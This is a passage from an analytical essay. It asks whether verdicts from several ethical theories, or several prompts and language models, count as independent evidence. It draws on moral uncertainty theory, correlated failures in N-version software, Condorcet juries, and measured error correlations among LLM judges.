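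Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised the method in 1993. They argued that if one of the models is known to be true, a result they all share must be true, but if all of them might be false, their agreement may only reflect something they have in common. Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that an inference is more reliable when several models support it, and said this had once seemed too obvious to need an argument.

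William Wimsatt, another defender of robustness, warned that it can be an illusion when the methods aren't independent. Later philosophers tried to define the independence that models would need. One proposal is that if a result is true, the probability of deriving it with one simplifying assumption shouldn't depend on whether you can derive it with another. Harris (2021), in *The Epistemic Value of Independent Lies*, argued that this is implausible. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* defends robustness, but concedes that robust models violate the condition and that their agreement doesn't establish that a result is true. The condition is hard to meet when models share a core. If a result follows under one simplification, the core is probably producing it, so the result will probably follow under another.

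*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2006) seems to give the most useful answer. Weisberg argues that robust results can have some confirmation once you state them properly, as conditional claims that the result will usually follow if the world has the structure that the models share.

The corresponding claim in ethics would be that if what the theories share is correct, this action is wrong. Knowing this means you don't have to settle the dispute between Kant and Mill before you act, but it gives you no new reason to believe what the theories share.

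### Theories fitted to the same judgements

One thing ethical theories have in common is the way philosophers usually build them. John Rawls named this method *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You start with considered judgements, such as that slavery is wrong, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise one or the other until they fit.

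Act utilitarianism seems to permit convicting an innocent man to prevent a riot. Some utilitarians moved to rule utilitarianism in response, which can forbid it. MacAskill and colleagues note that many non-consequentialist theories are designed to fit common-sense intuitions closely.

The considered judgements are therefore much like the newspaper that Ann and Ben both read. Philosophers would have revised or abandoned most theories that permitted convicting the innocent man, so the remaining theories would condemn it whether or not the original judgement was correct. Their agreement about this case shows that philosophers fitted the theories to the judgement well, but it adds almost no evidence that the judgement is correct.

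*Consequentialising* makes it even easier to reproduce a rival theory's verdicts. Suppose a deontologist says you may not lie even to prevent five other people from lying. A consequentialist who ranks outcomes only by the number of lies would tell the lie. But a consequentialist could instead rank an outcome where she lies as worse, from her own standpoint, than one where five strangers do. Not lying then has the best outcome, so she agrees with the deontologist. Similar changes to the ranking can reproduce many other theories. Critics reply that this changes only the label, or that it fails for some theories, such as those that allow dilemmas where every option is wrong. Either way, if a consequentialist theory was built to match a deontological one, their agreement is not evidence.

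This objection is weaker for theories that philosophers haven't adjusted to fit common sense. Many utilitarians accept conclusions that most people find hard to believe, such as that you should give away most of your income. When such a theory does agree with common sense, the agreement isn't the result of adjustment. The objection is also weaker for new questions. No one revised Kantian ethics to settle how a self-driving car should change lanes, so agreement on that question could be evidence. But the verdicts would still depend on shared beliefs about what counts as harm and whose interests matter.

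### What is partly dependent agreement worth?

Partial dependence weakens evidence but doesn't have to remove it. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the verdicts of two theories in favour of an action, and let $A$ be the claim that the action is right. Whatever the dependence between them, the evidence from both is

$$\log\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \neg A)} = \log\frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg A)} + \log\frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, A)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A)}.$$

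In a 2001 paper on independent evidence, Branden Fitelson counts two pieces of evidence as independent if each supports the claim just as strongly whether or not you already have the other. $E_1$ then makes no difference to the last term of the formula. If the second verdict is a copy, the last term is 0. Most cases fall between full independence and copying. When Ben was equally likely to be an eyewitness or to be repeating Ann, hearing him multiplied the odds by 1.5 instead of 4. On the logarithmic scale, that is about 29% of the weight of an independent report.

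Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found that reports from one source can be more convincing than reports from two. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being perfect. Otherwise it is useless and gives a positive result at random 20% of the time. If two separate instruments of this kind each give a positive result, the odds in favour of the claim rise by a factor of about 5. If one instrument gives two positive results, they rise by a factor of 7.25. A useless instrument would give two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works.

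This requires a useless instrument to give a new random result each time. But when philosophers fit five theories to one considered judgement, they don't test the judgement five times. If it is mistaken, all five theories inherit the mistake, so their agreement is no evidence of whether the judgement was reliable.

Philosophers also disagree about what dependent *believers* add. Thomas Kelly argues that a widely shared belief is much weaker evidence if the people who hold it didn't reach it independently. Jennifer Lackey replies that people who get a belief from the same source can still add weight if each uses their own judgement about whether to trust it. On this view, a moral tradition adds weight to a common intuition if its members examined it and kept it when they could have rejected it.

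Zach Barnett proposes a test for agreement, which is how predictable it was. If you were certain that twenty people would agree, their shared opinion is no stronger evidence than the opinion of one of them. By this test, the agreement between Kantians and utilitarians that torturing someone for fun is wrong adds very little, because anyone could have predicted it. Their agreement on a new and difficult question could add much more.

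So the witness reading is reasonable for some questions, but it doesn't justify multiplying the verdicts as if they were independent. You would need to know how often each theory is right and how often they are wrong together, and hard moral questions have no known answers to check against.

### A settlement instead of a probability

You might also think each theory deserves some influence, without treating its verdict as evidence. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Newberry and Ord developed the idea by having delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small minorities. The parliament then adopts the option with the most votes, so that an option with little support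 can't win by luck.

Newberry and Ord think this parliament would probably choose the lentil curry for Kira. Only 30% of her credence is in views that permit it, but no delegate would strongly object to it, while most would strongly oppose the pork pie. The linguine is still the dinner most likely to be permissible, but the parliament is looking for an acceptable compromise.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. It selects the option with the highest

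$$\prod_i \left(u_i(a) - d_i\right)^{C_i},$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the value of the option according to theory $i$, and $d_i$ is the value if the parties fail to agree. This looks similar to a product of experts, but it multiplies gains instead of probabilities, so it doesn't assume independent evidence. The exponents add up to 1, which prevents copies from adding weight.

One of their examples fits the home-care robot from the discussion of Zadeh's paradox. Suppose drugging the woman's soup is worth 1 to a consequentialist and 0 to a deontologist, leaving her alone is worth 0 to the consequentialist and 1 to the deontologist, and phoning her daughter is worth 0.7 to both. With equal credences and both $d_i$ at 0, the phone call scores 0.7, each of the other actions scores 0, and a coin flip between those two scores 0.5. The phone call scores highest for any credence in consequentialism between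 30% and 70%.

When two theories rank the only two options in opposite ways, the solution can be a lottery. If $d_i$ is the value of theory $i$'s worse option, each theory gets its preferred option with probability equal to your credence in that theory. With 60% credence in the theory that favours drugging the soup, the robot might then drug it 60% of the time. The 60% is that theory's share of the decision, not a degree of confidence that a particular decision is right, although the two would look the same in a reward file.

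It is also unclear what $d_i$ should be. People who fail to agree on a wage can walk away, but nothing in particular happens when ethical theories fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that their bargaining approach is worse than at least one way of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), each theory receives a share of your resources in proportion to your credence in it, and the theories bargain with those shares.

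#### Voting in learning agents

Ecoffet and Lehman built two voting schemes for reinforcement learning. Both are meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of the scale of its rewards. In *Nash voting*, which uses another of John Nash's ideas, each theory has its own learning agent, which spends a limited budget of votes for or against actions. The action with the highest credence-weighted total wins.

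Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence always determined the outcome of a simple trolley problem, however many people were on the track. Each agent had only one decision to vote on, so it used its whole budget. When a second trolley problem would follow, with an unknown number of people, the agents saved some votes if little was at stake in the first. In a problem with three options, Nash voting also almost never chose the compromise that was tolerable under both theories.

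In *variance voting*, the theories can't vote tactically. The scheme rescales each theory's values so that they have the same spread, and then adds them up:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i C_i\, \frac{Q_i(a) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $Q_i(a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ according to theory $i$, $\mu_i$ is the average of these values over the available actions, and $\sigma_i$ measures how much they typically vary. This scheme responded to stakes and selected the compromise, but adding an option that no theory favors can change which action it selects.

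Suppose a trolley will hit five people unless the agent diverts it towards one, and the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. Utilitarianism assigns −1 to diverting and −5 to doing nothing, while deontology assigns −1 to diverting and 0 to doing nothing. If every case is like this one, rescaling turns each theory's higher value into +1 and its lower value into −1, and the agent diverts the trolley because they have more credence in utilitarianism.

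Adding a "doomsday" button, as in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiment, changes the agent's choice even though neither theory recommends pressing it. The button has a value of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. It makes the utilitarian values much more spread out, so after rescaling, the gap between −1 and −5 shrinks from 2 to about 0.03. The deontological gap shrinks only from 2 to 0.22. The agent now does nothing and lets the trolley hit five people.

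Other ways of settling the matter have their own problems. Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that several rules that avoid comparing stakes across theories, including variance normalisation, can lead to a series of choices that is worse according to every theory you find plausible. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, do without credences and let the people responsible for a system rank the theories in order of priority. These are problems of fairness and consistency, and making the theories more independent wouldn't solve them.

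### How many theories are there?

All these methods need a list of theories, and it isn't obvious how to count them. Suppose a designer gives equal weight to consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and then splits consequentialism into its act and rule versions. If the four theories are weighted equally, consequentialism now has half of the total weight instead of a third, even though nobody has found a new argument for it.

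Published classifications differ in this way. AMULED has five clusters, including separate ones for care ethics and justice. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) divide ethics into three families of five subtheories each. They put care ethics under virtue ethics and contractualism under deontology. Contractualism is the closest of their subtheories to Rawls's theory of justice. They say they could have chosen any set of subtheories.

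Virtue ethics, care ethics and justice might support an action that consequentialism and the rest of deontology oppose. If these five clusters have equal weight, 60% of the weight is in favour. If Aijaz and colleagues' fifteen theories have equal weight instead, contractualism and the five kinds of virtue ethics are in favour, which is 6 out of 15, or 40%. The change of list alone reverses the majority.

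Dividing a theory's credence among its versions solves this problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. She then learns that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. If she follows whichever single theory has the most credence, she switches to the one that forbids the killing, because its 40% is now the largest share. The linear pool doesn't change, because the credences in the two versions still add up to 60%.

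Nash's bargaining formula has the same advantage, since $x^{0.3} \times x^{0.3} = x^{0.6}$. The ordinary product of experts doesn't, because each new version enters with a full exponent of 1. Someone still has to choose the credences. A designer who uses equal weights makes that choice by deciding which theories get a separate prompt.

If the theories are witnesses, a new version of a theory should count as further evidence only to the extent that its verdict could have differed from the first version's. Act and rule utilitarianism disagree about convicting an innocent man, so the second verdict is informative in that case. In most everyday cases they are almost guaranteed to agree, so the second verdict adds little.

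## Why do separately made sources fail together?

In the newspaper story, Ann's and Ben's reports counted as one because both had the same origin. But sources can fail together even when neither copies the other. Software engineers have tried to prevent shared failures since the 1970s by having programs written separately, yet these programs still failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain.

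### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Every copy of a program contains the same bugs, so running three copies gives no protection against them. In *N-version programming*, N teams each write a version from one specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on one input in a million. Engineers have used two-version systems in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling. Interest has revived now that language models can write extra versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

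Knight and Leveson ran an experiment in 1984 to test whether separately written programs fail independently, and reported it in a 1986 journal article, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program because a common set might have filtered out the shared bugs they were looking for.

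They ran the students' 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one fails are

$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = P_0 \sum_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

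The probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is $1 - P_0 - P_1$, where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probabilities that none fail and that exactly one fails. If the programs failed independently at their observed rates, this should happen on about 127 of the million inputs, but it happened on 1,255. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The same rates imply less than one input on which three or more programs fail, but there were 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

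Some programmers had made the same mistake. The students' shared environment doesn't explain this, since the common faults involved programs from both universities. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, you can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this, including all 37 times that another program failed for the same reason.

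Other joint failures came from quite different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson write that this puzzled them until they realised the failures were connected by what the programs had to compute for those inputs. Two programmers can make different mistakes on the same input if there are several ways to get it wrong.

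Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students. These critics had argued that the experiment used a casual programming process, a small problem and too little testing, and that their own more disciplined study had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs.

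This is one side's account of the dispute, but a later experiment led by NASA, whose team included one of the critics, supports it. That experiment used 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Extra versions still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A majority vote among three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, roughly 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single program. The benefit also varied a lot. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

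### Some cases are harder than others

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why programs might fail together even if the people who wrote them never met. Many people could have been hired to write the program, and the *difficulty* $\theta(x)$ of a case $x$ is the proportion of them whose program would fail on it.

Now pick two of them at random. On any particular case, their failures are independent, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the cases that the programs will meet gives

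$$P(\text{one fails}) = E[\theta], \qquad P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \left(E[\theta]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

The term $\left(E[\theta]\right)^2$ is the product of the two failure rates. The variance added to it is never negative, and is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose each source fails half the time on the hardest 10% of cases and never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 5%. Two sources fail together on 10% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5% of cases, while multiplying their failure rates gives 0.25%. The error grows with each further source:

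| Sources that all fail | Actual rate | Rate if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.25% | 10 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.0125% | 100 |
| 5 | 0.31% | 0.00003% | 10,000 |

Once you learn that one source has failed, you know the case is hard, so the next source has a 50% chance of failing too, rather than 5%.

These sources are independent given the case, but multiplying the strength of their reports requires independence given only the right answer. They lack that because a hard case makes all of them less reliable. On a hard yes-or-no case, each source does no better than a coin flip, so five matching answers are no evidence that the answer is right. Someone who doesn't know the case is hard would still treat them as very strong evidence.

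Making the sources more reliable doesn't necessarily make them more independent, because independence depends on how much difficulty varies from one input to another. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with programs that fail on average on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. When difficulty varied in a way they thought realistic, the vote needed seventeen versions to fail that rarely. They had to assume that variation because nobody had measured it.

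### Methods that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programmers come from the same population and work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider what happens if you deliberately give them different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

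$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the cases that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two fail together *less* often than independent sources would.

Suppose again that each method fails half the time on its own hardest 10% of cases and never otherwise. The rate of joint failure then depends on how far those cases overlap:

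| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 1.25% |
| 10% | 0.25%, as with independent sources |
| 0% | never |

This is the strongest theoretical argument for consulting different ethical theories, and it works even if the theories aren't independent in any deeper sense. But it requires the theories to differ in which cases are hard for them, not just in their reasoning.

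Ethical theories might partly meet this condition. A consequentialist has trouble when an action's long-term effects are unclear, a Kantian has trouble when duties conflict, and these are often different situations. But a judge also has to work out what is happening in the scene, and mistakes like GPT-4o-mini's on the grid in AMULED's milk world are equally easy to make under any theory. If most errors are of this kind, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are nearly the same function, and changing the theory barely reduces the covariance.

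A different method can also be a worse one. Two programs written with method A in the example fail together on 2.5% of cases. Suppose method B fails mostly on other cases, but is so unreliable that it also fails 60% of the time on A's hard cases. One program of each kind then fails together on 10% × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3% of cases, so using A twice would have been better. Similarly, a theory prompt that confuses the model will produce errors on different cases, which makes the prompts' errors less correlated without making the combined verdict any better.

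There is little evidence that negative covariance occurs in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 27 programs and a negative one in an experiment where researchers had planted errors in programs, but the comparison in that experiment was rather contrived. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application, so you have to measure it. For software that must almost never fail, measuring it may be impossible. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

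Measuring it is more practical for theory prompts, which presumably fail much more often, as long as you have cases with known answers. At temperature 0, each prompt essentially either fails on a case or doesn't, so its difficulty is always 0 or 1. Littlewood and colleagues show that the covariance formula still holds. If both prompts have the same failure rate $p$, the *error correlation* $\rho$ is

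$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both fail}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

The correlation between failures is 0 if the sources fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For the two sources that each fail half the time on the same hard 10% of cases, it is 0.47.

### How many sources do you really have?

The error correlation can also tell you roughly how many independent sources a group is worth. Suppose $n$ sources each estimate a number, such as the harm an action would do. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two sources have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

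$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right].$$

The average of $m$ independent sources would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the *effective number of sources*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$ and never exceeds it:

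| Error correlation | Five sources are worth | Any number of sources is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for normally distributed errors and called them "remarkably low". If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand sources give less information than two independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising that one more correlated expert usually adds so little.

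The formula is for averages of numbers, but it can be a good approximation for yes-or-no reports. When Ben was equally likely to have seen the crash or to be repeating Ann, their error correlation was 0.5, so the formula counts them as 1.33 witnesses. The exact calculation gave Ben's report about 29% of the weight of an independent one, which makes 1.29 witnesses. If five theory prompts had the same correlation and all gave an action 80%, they would be worth about 1.67 independent reports. The odds in the action's favour would be about 10 to 1, instead of the 1,024 to 1 from multiplying all five odds together.

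A bias that is the same in every case is a separate problem, because a constant error doesn't affect the correlation. For example, the answers to every prompt might underestimate the harm to animals by the same amount.

### When a larger jury does worse

The best-known argument for trusting a majority also depends on independence. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the jury grows.

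Suppose jurors are right 80% of the time on average, but cases differ in difficulty. In three quarters of cases, 95% of possible jurors would get the answer right. The remaining cases are misleading, and only 35% would. This is how often a majority of randomly chosen jurors is right:

| Jurors | If votes are independent | If a quarter of cases are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% |
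| 5 | 94% | 81% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 75% |

When some cases are misleading, adding jurors improves the verdicts a little at first and then makes them worse. A large jury almost always gets the ordinary cases right and the misleading ones wrong, while a single juror has a 35% chance of judging a misleading case correctly.

Eckhardt and Lee derived the same limit for programs. As the number of versions grows, the majority fails on the inputs where more than half of the population would fail, plus half of any inputs where the population is evenly split. In one of their examples, seven versions did better than any larger number. They also proved that if no input makes more than half the population fail, a majority vote is on average at least as reliable as a single version.

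Condorcet's argument therefore requires jurors who are usually right about the particular kind of case in front of them, not just usually right overall. When most people of a period share a moral mistake, such as accepting slavery, the case is misleading in this sense.

The effective number of sources doesn't show this problem. The error correlation in the example is 0.42, so by the formula, the 101 jurors are equivalent to 2.3 sources. That suggests their majority verdict should be more accurate than one juror's, but it is less accurate. The correlation measures the average overlap in errors, while the accuracy of a majority vote depends on whether there are cases where most sources are wrong. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a related reason that a single correlation could describe how programs fail together.

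### Asking the same person twice

One model answering five prompts is more like one person answering the same question five times than like five different programmers or jurors. Psychologists have measured how much it helps to ask the same person repeatedly.

In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they then asked for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Steegen et al. (2014) repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance and found the same benefit in both cases.

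But averaging two answers from one person isn't nearly as good as averaging answers from two people, according to the summary of the paper in Slow Searching's *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2014). Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess helps about a tenth as much as a guess from somebody else. A second guess made three weeks later, when people had presumably forgotten some of their first reasoning, helps about a third as much.

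These figures can be converted into correlations. Averaging two equally good guesses reduces the squared error by a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, so the benefit is proportional to $1-\rho$. If another person's errors were unrelated to yours, a benefit one tenth as large would mean that your own two guesses have an error correlation of 0.9. If that correlation stayed the same for further guesses, any number of your own guesses would be worth at most 1.1 independent people's. With three weeks between guesses, the limit would be 1.5. The true limits are probably lower, since different people's errors are usually somewhat related too.

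When we prompt a model with different ethical theories, we ask it to take a new perspective each time, not just to guess again. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tested something similar in 2009, when they had people guess the dates of historical events. Some participants then had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new guess based on those reasons. Averaging the two guesses helped them more than it helped people who had simply guessed again. They gained about half as much as they would have from averaging their first guess with another person's.

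So changing perspective can make one mind's errors less alike. But Herzog and Hertwig told people to look for what might be wrong with their first answer, such as a fact they had overlooked. A theory prompt only tells the model which moral considerations to apply.

*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) reports a comparison even closer to the choice a designer faces. Experts estimated how strongly pairs of quantities were correlated, each using several methods. Averaging across methods improved accuracy, and so did averaging across experts, both with diminishing returns, but adding experts generally helped much more than adding methods. If a model is like an expert and a theory prompt is like a method, a designer who can make five calls should probably make some of them to other models, unless measurements on language models show that errors are as closely related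 across models as within one model.

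## How independent are one model's answers to different prompts?

When one language model plays several roles, the roles tend to make the same mistakes, so the answers to three prompts may give little more information than the answer to one. Researchers have measured this on questions with known answers, such as whether a document supports a claim. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often prompts based on different ethical theories are wrong on the same questions, partly because it is hard to define a mistake on a moral question.

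### One model in three roles

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The model answered in three roles. The *skeptic* looks for contradictions and missing support, the *advocate* accepts paraphrases and direct inferences as support, and the *domain expert* checks details such as quantities and relations. All three read the same claim and the same evidence. The last column of this table applies the formula for the effective number of sources to the average of the three error correlations:

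| Dataset | Skeptic and advocate | Skeptic and expert | Advocate and expert | Three roles are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Wikipedia claims that must all hold | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| Invented answers to questions | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Invented details in summaries of documents | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1.27 |
| Wikipedia claims with subtle edits | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.31 |
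| Scientific claims | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.37 |
| Single Wikipedia claims | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.44 |
| All six pooled | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 1.28 |

So three roles are worth about 1.3 independent sources. The skeptic's errors differ considerably from the advocate's on the last two datasets, which suggests that a prompt can make one model's mistakes less alike. But the advocate's and domain expert's instructions sound just as different, and their errors on single Wikipedia claims have a correlation of 0.93. You can't tell from the wording of two prompts whether the model's errors under them will be related.

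The skeptic's independence also had little effect on the final answer. The panel followed any two roles that agreed, so the advocate and the expert could outvote the skeptic even though their two votes represented nearly one opinion. AMULED's credibility weights would have a similar effect, since they are higher for reports that are close to each other.

The roles read one another's arguments before giving their final verdicts, which may have raised these correlations. Ji doesn't say whether the correlations come from before or after that exchange. AMULED runs its prompts separately, so its answers might share somewhat fewer errors.

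Better prompts didn't solve the problem. Ji used an automatic search to rewrite the roles' instructions based on the panel's failures, then compared the original panel with seven rewritten ones on 120 new examples. All eight panels were wrong on the same 49 examples. If they had failed independently at their actual rates, you would expect less than one such example. Some overlap was inevitable, because several of the panels kept some of the original instructions. Still, the best rewritten panel solved every example that any other rewritten panel solved, so combining them couldn't have improved on it. In 40 of the 49 shared failures, the panels rejected a claim that the evidence supported, which looks more like a common bias than unrelated errors.

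### Do more distinct instructions help?

Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, wrote and tested a much larger set of 31 personas. They had three open models answer as each persona, choosing which of two stories was more like a third. Eighteen personas were "practitioners", most with an explicit way of reading, such as a postcolonial critic or an ethicist. The other thirteen were lay people, including a taxi driver and a pirate.

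The practitioners' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and the lay people's had 0.46. Practitioners were wrong 29% of the time on average. If their errors were unrelated, two practitioners would both be wrong in about 8% of cases, but both were wrong in 16%. At these correlations, any number of practitioners is worth at most 2.6 independent sources, and any number of lay people at most 2.2.

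This is encouraging for theory prompts, which resemble the practitioners more than the pirate. But the difference had only a small effect on accuracy. The majority answer was right 76.0% of the time for practitioners and 75.3% for lay people, a difference of one or two stories out of 200. On Gemma 3, one of the three models, the lay people did slightly better.

The results from Gemma 3 alone also show how little adding personas can improve accuracy. A single persona was right 71.9% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 31 was right 74.5% of the time. A majority vote of 31 independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right more than 99% of the time.

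A third experiment compared the effects of changing the persona and changing the model. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) gave nine models 100 open-ended prompts on topics such as the meaning of life, and ran each model with five personality profiles. They then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the source of an answer from its concepts. It identified the right model 88% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It identified the right persona only 10% of the time, compared with 2% after they shuffled the persona labels. Even among answers from a single model, it identified the right persona 32% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

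So changing the persona changes the answer, but changing the model changes it far more. These questions have no correct answers, so the result measures how similar the answers are, not how often they are wrong together. A theory prompt may also change an answer more than a personality profile does, because the theory specifies what should count as a reason.

### Would different models be better?

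*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice tests. On a test with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another test, where most questions had nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

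These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong on the same question, so they aren't error correlations. On a yes-or-no question the figure would always be 100%, since there is only one wrong answer.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore make a panel less diverse.

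In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured error correlations among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. On the main dataset of 1,000 sentence pairs, the average error correlation was 0.39, making the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The first five alone were equivalent to almost 2.0. On two other datasets, the figures for all nine were 2.4 and 2.5. Human annotators scored 4.0 to 5.8 by the same measure.

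The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge got 71.8% on the main dataset and beat the panel on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Voting that gives reliable judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, even when the correct answers were used to set the weights.

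All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9% of them. If they had been independent, unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee's theory of difficult cases may explain this, although Kohli found that difficulty accounted for only about 7% of the gap. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, not by how many models failed. A sentence pair can be easy for people and hard for nearly every language model, so the result doesn't rule out the theory. But it means a designer can't find the errors the models share just by looking for questions that divide people.

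A designer limited to five calls has to choose between changing the prompt and changing the model. Five sources with Ji's average correlation of 0.67 are equivalent to 1.35 independent ones, while five with Kohli's 0.39 are equivalent to 1.95. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks. Upravitelev and colleagues' data allow a better one. Voting among personas on a single model raised accuracy by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points over the average persona, and drawing the voters from all three models raised it by 9.2.

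Changing the model therefore seems to help more, but not by a lot. The mixed group scored less than one point above the group that used only Gemma 3, because it also included a much weaker model.

### How often do one model's theories disagree?

The most direct evidence on theory prompts comes from a training dataset in *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026), which used 680 two-option dilemmas that had divided human annotators. An and Du prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to reason and choose as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, with separate instructions and worked examples for each. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. The utilitarian answer was to kill the soldier, and the other two were to refuse.

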